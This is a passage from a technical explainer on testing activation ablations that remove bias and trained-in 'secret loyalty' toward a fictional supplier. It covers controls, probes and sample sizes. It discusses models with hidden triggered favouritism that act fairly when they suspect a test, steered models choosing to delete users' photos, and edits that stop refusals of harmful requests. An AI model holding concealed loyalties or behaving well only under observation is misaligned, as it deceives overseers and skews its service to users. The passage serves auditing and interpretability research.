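Steering can also make treatment equal by extending an insult to everyone. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B to rewrite biased statements. Given "Boys are careless", the model wrote "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility."

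Another way to shrink the gap is to stop answering. Li and colleagues found this problem in BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". The standard bias score for these questions is:

score = (share answered with a group) × (2p − 1)

Here p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. For the pumps, p can be the share of recommendations that go to Arden. If the assistant always recommends a supplier and picks Arden 62 percent of the time, the score is 1 × 0.24 = 0.24, the same as the original 24-point gap. If it declines half the orders and splits the rest in the same way, the score falls to 0.12, even though the assistant favours Arden just as much whenever it makes a choice.

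Other BBQ questions contain enough information to identify the right group. When Li and colleagues removed the stereotype direction, 20.8 percent of the answers to 1,500 such questions changed to "unknown". For questions about religion, 83 percent of the answers changed to "unknown", and accuracy fell from 48.4 percent to 8.4 percent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect in a separate test on questions about age.

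These figures come from a very strong edit, and the problem did not occur in every case. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction lowered the model's preference for stereotyped answers with little change in how often it answered. The change in how often the model answered explained more than half of the change in stereotyped answers in only 17 percent of 99 combinations of model and settings.

A different direction caused less damage. Li and colleagues computed it from gradients, which measure how small changes to the activations affect the model's score for each possible answer. They compared it with the usual difference-in-means direction in Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that had played no part in finding either one:

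| Direction removed | Change in "unknown" answers | Accuracy when the answer is clear | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.3% | 11.6 |
| Difference in means | +7.1 points | 45.8% | 101.3 |
| Gradient | −0.5 points | 49.3% | 12.8 |

In one of the two models, removing the gradient direction also reduced the preference for stereotyped answers more than removing the difference in means did. In the other, Llama-3.2-3B, removing the gradient direction slightly increased that preference, while removing the difference in means reduced it.

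*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a related failure in steering against social bias. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in models with only pretraining, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. A purchasing assistant would normally be a fine-tuned model.

### Effects on other biases

An edit can leave a model's general ability intact and still change how it treats people or products that the edit did not target. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early attempt to measure this, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time. MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

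Changing features had side effects even within the safe range. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. The texts that activate a feature were therefore a poor guide to its effects. But features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with little loss of accuracy.

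Anthropic added directions instead of removing them and suggested zeroing them as future work. Later in 2024, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that steering a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered the model's scores on factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated feature lowered them by a similar amount, so much of the harm probably came from changing the activations, whichever feature was steered.

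Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested removal as well as addition, using 17 datasets. They divided the improvement in the targeted behaviour by the typical size of the changes in other behaviours, so a higher ratio means fewer side effects for the same benefit:

| Target | Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce social bias | Directional ablation | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
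| Reduce social bias | Affine editing | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| Stop refusing harmful requests | Directional ablation | – | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| Stop refusing harmful requests | Affine editing | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |

Ablation had the better ratio for social bias, and affine editing for harmful requests. This comparison does not settle whether it is better to set the component along a direction to zero or to a neutral value, because Siu and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and affine editing at only one. They also excluded directions that greatly changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions, which would probably rule out failures as severe as Gemma-3's.

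The side effects were smallest on reasoning tests, averaging under 2 percent. They were largest for moral and political judgements and for a group of social behaviours that includes flattery and favouring particular brands in recommendations. So an edit meant to remove one kind of favouritism could create or strengthen another without changing a reasoning score. Goyal and Daumé, who study the side effects of steering, therefore test fluency and unrelated abilities separately from behaviours close to the target.

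The best evidence on LEACE's side effects comes from three Llama models that Limisiewicz and colleagues edited to remove gender stereotypes. Accuracy on the two parts of a science test fell by 0.1 to 4.1 points. Perplexity rose from 21.3 to 23.8 in Llama 2 7B but stayed at 19.7 in Llama 2 13B. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not test directional ablation or affine editing, so this damage can't be compared directly with the damage from those edits.

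The greater damage was to gender information that the models should have kept. In Llama 2 13B, plain LEACE reduced the effect of stereotypes on pronouns by 60 percent, but it also halved the effect of factual gender. The selective variant described earlier preserved more of that factual effect.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited a translation model. In translations from English into Czech, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles fell from 26.3 points to 21.6, but the gap between male and female roles rose from 2.1 points to 17.7. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found similar spillovers between race, religion and other categories, some of them beneficial. An edit that ends the purchasing assistant's favour toward Arden might also change how the assistant treats small or foreign suppliers, and a test with only Arden and Belmont would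 not detect the change.

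## How should an ablation test be run so that its result can be trusted?

The favouritism gap can shrink after an edit for reasons unrelated to special status, or survive because the researcher removed too little. The following protocol checks for both problems in the purchasing assistant. Arden is fictional, so a researcher can train the favouritism into an open model and know it is there.

### Creating and measuring the gap

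The researcher fine-tunes two copies of an open model on purchasing conversations that involve twenty invented suppliers. One supplier, Arden, wins most of the close calls in the loyal copy's data, while all suppliers win equally often in the control copy's data. Both datasets should include plenty of ordinary conversations, because narrow training leaves traces that make a direction unrealistically easy to find.

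Each test order has two offers of similar value, X and Y. The assistant sees the order once with Arden making offer X and Belmont making offer Y, and once with the names swapped. The researcher also varies which offer comes first. The gap is:

gap = P(chooses X when Arden offers it) − P(chooses X when Belmont offers it)

In the original example, this is 62 − 38 = 24 percentage points. The control copy's gap should be close to zero.

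Belmont should not be the only control. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to favour one politician, without examples that put other politicians in that one's place. The model also behaved loyally toward other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly toward politicians who resembled the favoured one. If Belmont resembles Arden, the model may favour Belmont somewhat too, and the gap between the two would then understate its favouritism toward Arden.

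The researcher should also ask the model which offer to reject. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a similar check on Qwen 2.5 32B after steering it along a direction for pain. The steered model often chose harmful buttons, such as one that deleted the user's photos, over harmless ones. But when asked which button was better to press and then which was worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52 percent of prompts. An assistant that answers "Arden" to both purchasing questions may likewise be biased toward the name without rating Arden's offers as better.

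### Fitting the direction on some orders and testing it on others

The researcher finds the direction using some kinds of order, such as pumps and valves, and tests it on others, such as cables and office furniture. The interaction contrast described earlier is a good way to find the direction. The researcher chooses the layer and the neutral value using a third set of orders, because trying forty layers on the test orders and reporting the best one could make a useless edit look effective.

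The test orders should also differ in style from the fitting orders. Lamerton and Roger generated their test conversations with Grok-4 and their training conversations with DeepSeek and Llama models, so success could not depend on one model's phrasing. The researcher can then swap the fitting and test orders and repeat the experiment, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*.

For the main edit, the researcher sets the component along the direction to the control suppliers' average, at every layer and token. The researcher then measures the component again while the edited model runs, to check that the edit worked. Tagliabue and colleagues reduced the component along their pain direction to zero at every layer by editing the weights, but some of their edits to the running model reduced it by only about 40 percent.

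### What to compare the edit with

The same test orders go through every version of the model:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No edit | Measures the original gap |
| Arden direction removed | Tests the hypothesis |
| A random direction removed, repeated 100 times | Measures what any edit of this size does |
| A control supplier's direction removed | Checks whether the effect is specific to Arden |
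| Several Arden directions removed together | Tests for redundant encoding |
| The same number of random directions removed together | Provides the comparison for the previous edit |
| Arden's whole activation replaced with Belmont's | Measures the effect of everything that differs at those layers and tokens |

The random edits have to change the activations by about as much as the main edit does. Using unit vectors does not guarantee this. One solution is to compute the activations' principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The researcher then mixes these components at random to form directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the Arden direction.

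An ablation should be compared with many random directions, each run separately, rather than with one random direction or the average of ten. In their steering experiments, Tagliabue and colleagues first compared the pain direction with ten pooled random directions. The 32B model chose harmful buttons that promised relief significantly more often under the pain direction than under the random ones. They later ran 100 random directions separately, and 22 of them led the model to choose these buttons at least as often as the pain direction did. On four comparisons without a promise of relief, no more than 5 of the 100 matched or exceeded the pain direction. For the pumps, the researcher should report how many of the random edits close the gap at least as much as the Arden edit does.

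A related direction is a stricter control than a random one. When the steered model could either delete the user's photos or do nothing, it deleted them 75 percent of the time under the pain direction, 59 percent under a sadness direction and 13 percent under a random one. When the alternative to deleting them was turning on a lamp, the figures were 83, 10 and 8 percent. If the test had used only the first choice and a random control, the effect would have seemed far more specific to pain than it was. Similarly, if removing a control supplier's direction also closes Arden's gap, the assistant may need that kind of information to tell suppliers apart.

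### Amnesic probing and its random control

Amnesic probing, an older method for testing whether a model uses some piece of information, already included the random control. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove grammatical properties from the language model BERT, then measured how well it still predicted words. They compared each result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

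Probes could detect some properties that the model did not use to predict words. One probe was 85 percent accurate at detecting where phrases begin, but removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94 percent. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90 percent.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. BERT's original accuracy was 94.1 percent:

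| Property removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, the random edits did more damage than INLP, so those results were no evidence that BERT uses those properties. INLP applied between 240 and 779 projections, compared with 12 to 45 for LEACE. With LEACE, removing each property did more damage than the random control. The INLP results suggested that BERT could hardly predict words without grammatical relations, but removing them with LEACE lowered its accuracy by only 7 points.

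### When an edit closes the gap for the wrong reason

Even an edit that outperforms every random direction can mislead. In the earlier two-coordinate example, based on the work of Makelov and colleagues, neither coordinate causes the favouritism. The first coordinate is +1 for Arden and −1 for Belmont but has no effect. The second is normally 0 but would produce favour if it were positive.

Suppose the researcher removes the direction (0.71, 0.71). Arden's coordinates change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and Belmont's from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). The later layer now favours Belmont, which could cancel the original favour toward Arden and close the gap without removing the cause of the favouritism.

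Replacing Arden's whole activation with Belmont's exposes the problem, because it changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and has no effect on the model's choice. If an edit to one direction has a much larger effect than replacing the whole activation, the edit has probably created an influence that the model does not normally have. The two names should have the same number of tokens for this comparison, so that their activations line up.

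Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to it than edits inside MLP layers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem perfectly good. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

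*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Training a direction to change the output as much as possible tends to select such parts. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess effect. A researcher should therefore not choose the Arden direction by how much it closes the gap. A difference in means avoids this problem because it is calculated without using the effect of the edit.

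It also helps to check individual orders. If the edit removes the influence of Arden's name, it should mostly change the recommendations that also change when the researcher replaces the name in the prompt. An edit can fail this check even if it reduces the gap by the right amount. In the symptom experiment by Toker and colleagues, the effects LEACE predicted for individual texts had an average error of 0.65 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.36 for the best method.

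### Checking what is still readable

The researcher trains new probes on the edited activations. As with LEACE, the label has to vary while the name stays the same. For each order, the label could be how much more likely the unedited assistant is to choose an offer when it comes from Arden.

Some of this may be predictable from the order alone, since a name probably matters more when the offers are close. Training the same kind of probe on the control copy's activations measures how much. In a similar check in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a probe on Llama 70B's activations predicted with 87 percent accuracy whether that model would ask a clarifying question, where chance was 50 percent. A probe on a much smaller model that had not written the responses reached 72 percent, so much of the behaviour was predictable from the prompts alone.

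The researcher needs to check for remaining information with both a linear probe and a small neural network, because LEACE and mean differences leave nonlinear information in place. Later layers need testing too. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the removal.

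### Starting with a behaviour that exists

An edit cannot remove a behaviour that the model does not already show. Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain direction in 25 open models, and adding it made all of them express distress. They then removed the direction and gave the models 100 conversations in which users insulted, rejected or manipulated them. In 24 of the 25 models, the responses stayed essentially the same.

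The unedited models showed no distress when users were hostile. They mostly agreed with the user or wrote that an AI has no feelings. The direction may therefore still play a part in distress, and the researchers conclude only that removing it did not change this ordinary behaviour. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which treated the hostility as a joke in up to 26 of 100 conversations after the edit and in none before.

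A loyalty can also be present in one test and almost absent from another. Lamerton and Roger trained three models on data in which loyal examples were rare. The models behaved loyally in 56 to 65 percent of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, but in only 3 of 300 conversations run by the auditing agent Petri. A researcher who tested an ablation on the Petri conversations would have found almost no loyalty before or after the edit. The gap before the edit therefore has to be clearly above zero on the same orders the researcher uses to test the edit.

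### How many orders the test needs

Suppose the assistant recommends Arden 70 percent of the time before an edit and 60 percent afterwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this fall at the 5 percent significance level, with different orders before and after, each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / 0.1² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Fewer orders are usually needed if the same ones are used before and after the ablation. McNemar's test suits this design and counts only the orders whose recommendation changes. If 15 percent of orders switch away from Arden and 5 percent switch toward it, about 155 orders are enough.

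Showing that the gap has gone takes many more. The researcher first has to decide how small a gap counts as gone, for example less than 5 points in either direction. The edit passes if one test rules out a gap of +5 points and another rules out a gap of −5. If the true gap is zero and the assistant chooses each offer half the time, the number of orders, each run with both assignments of names, is:

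n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,700

"No significant difference" is a much weaker result. Suppose the researcher uses 200 orders and the gap falls from 24 points to 8. A standard test would not find the remaining gap significant (p ≈ 0.11), even though a third of the favouritism is left. Even a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of about 10 points.

The figure of 1,700 orders assumes that the assistant's choices under the two assignments of names are independent. Fewer orders are enough if the offers themselves determine most choices. For example, about 685 would be enough if the edited assistant chose the same supplier under both assignments only 20 percent of the time.

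Repeating an order with different random seeds adds less information than using a new order. If answers to the same order have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers from running 200 orders ten times each are worth only about 360 independent answers. Tagliabue and colleagues had 808 choices for each comparison, but these came from 101 scenarios, so they analysed the results by scenario. They estimated an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point shift.

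Scoring errors can also keep a gap from reaching zero. The judge model that Lamerton and Roger used disagreed with human labels in 5 of 50 conversations, and all five were false positives for loyalty. A judge like this would still label some conversations as loyal after a perfect edit. Testing with purchasing recommendations avoids the problem because a program can read the chosen name.

### What each outcome supports

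The table is for tests with a clear gap before the edit and enough orders to measure a change. "Capability" means accuracy on orders where one offer is plainly better, plus performance on the other side-effect checks described earlier.

| Outcome | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism falls, capability holds | The choices depended on the removed direction, if the control edits did much less | Test new suppliers and kinds of order |
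| Favouritism and capability both fall | Little, because the assistant may no longer understand the offers | Try a smaller edit or a better neutral value |
| Favouritism stays, effect of the name still readable | The edit was incomplete, or the model has another copy of the information | Remove the remaining readable directions together |
| Favouritism stays, effect of the name unreadable | The choices probably don't depend on anything the probes could detect where they looked | Test other layers and tokens |

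Even the best outcome doesn't identify what the direction represents. It could represent familiarity instead of special status, but the control suppliers and the interaction contrast help rule out familiarity.

### When the favoured party is unknown

A researcher who doesn't know the name of the favoured entity has to test many candidates. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying every combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible activating condition, but warn that a broad search would require too many audits. With 50 beneficiaries, 20 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, it would take 20,000. Computing the interaction contrast for each candidate might take less work. According to the research programme MATS, a group led by Lamerton and Joe Kwon plans to audit models with secret loyalties by examining their internals.

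Testing many candidates also produces false alarms. At the 5 percent level, 50 candidates with no effect would yield two or three. A stricter level avoids most of these but needs more data. According to *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a test at the 0.1 percent level has a 1.7 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 percent and 0 percent with 20 items, and a 92 percent chance with 50. The researcher can also screen all the candidates on one set of orders and retest the few strongest on another.

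### When the favouritism has a trigger

Suppose again that the assistant favours Arden only on orders for delivery to one port. If 1 percent of orders go there and the gap on those orders is 70 points, the average gap across all orders is 0.7 points. A random sample of 200 orders would include about two deliveries to the port, with a 13 percent chance of including none. The researcher therefore has to measure the gap separately on orders with and without the suspected trigger.

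An edit might stop the favouritism only by making the assistant unable to recognise the port. To check for this, the researcher can train both copies to respond to the port in a second, harmless way, such as mentioning a customs form whenever an order goes there. If the edited assistant still mentions the form but no longer favours Arden, it can still recognise the port, and the edit has affected something more specific to the favouritism.

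### When the model suspects a test

A model that behaves fairly whenever it detects signs of a test may show no favouritism for the ablation to remove. Tagliabue and colleagues expect the most advanced deployed models to recognise their button experiment as a test, which could suppress or distort the behaviour. Their steered models still chose harmful options. They suggest that either these models did not recognise the test or steering made them less able to recognise it.

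An ablation might make the assistant more suspicious that it is being tested, and the gap could then close because the assistant was behaving well for the test. The researcher should therefore count how often the assistant mentions being tested before and after the edit, although it may suspect a test without mentioning it. The researcher can also run realistic orders, with ordinary email threads and attachments, alongside obvious test questions. If the gap closed only on the test questions, that would suggest the edit had changed how the assistant responds to tests.

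### When further training brings the favouritism back

An edited assistant may also learn to favour Arden again if it is trained further. If the edit changed the weights, training can reverse that change. If the edit is applied while the model runs, the direction stays blocked, but training can still teach later layers to use other information.

A control in amnesic probing suggests how this could happen. After removing a property from BERT, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the final word-prediction step. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose from 62 to 97 percent. They had put the removed information back, so this did not test relearning. But in the purchasing case, the name "Arden" is always in the prompt, so the assistant already has a label it could use to relearn the favouritism.

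To test this, the researcher can apply the same edit to the control copy, then train both edited copies on the same small set of examples that favour Arden. If the loyal copy regains its gap after 20 examples and the control copy needs 500 to reach it, much of what the loyal copy had learned probably survived the edit. If both need about 500, the test gives no sign that anything survived. A separate run on ordinary purchasing data without favouritism would test whether routine updates alone can bring the gap back.

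The number of examples needed will depend on the loyalty. After 896 examples, a model trained by Lamerton and Roger answered a fixed phrase with a fixed message every time. The narrow political loyalty they trained needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 percent. If an edited version of the politically loyal model became loyal again after a few hundred conversations, the edit would have suppressed the loyalty without removing most of what the model had learned.
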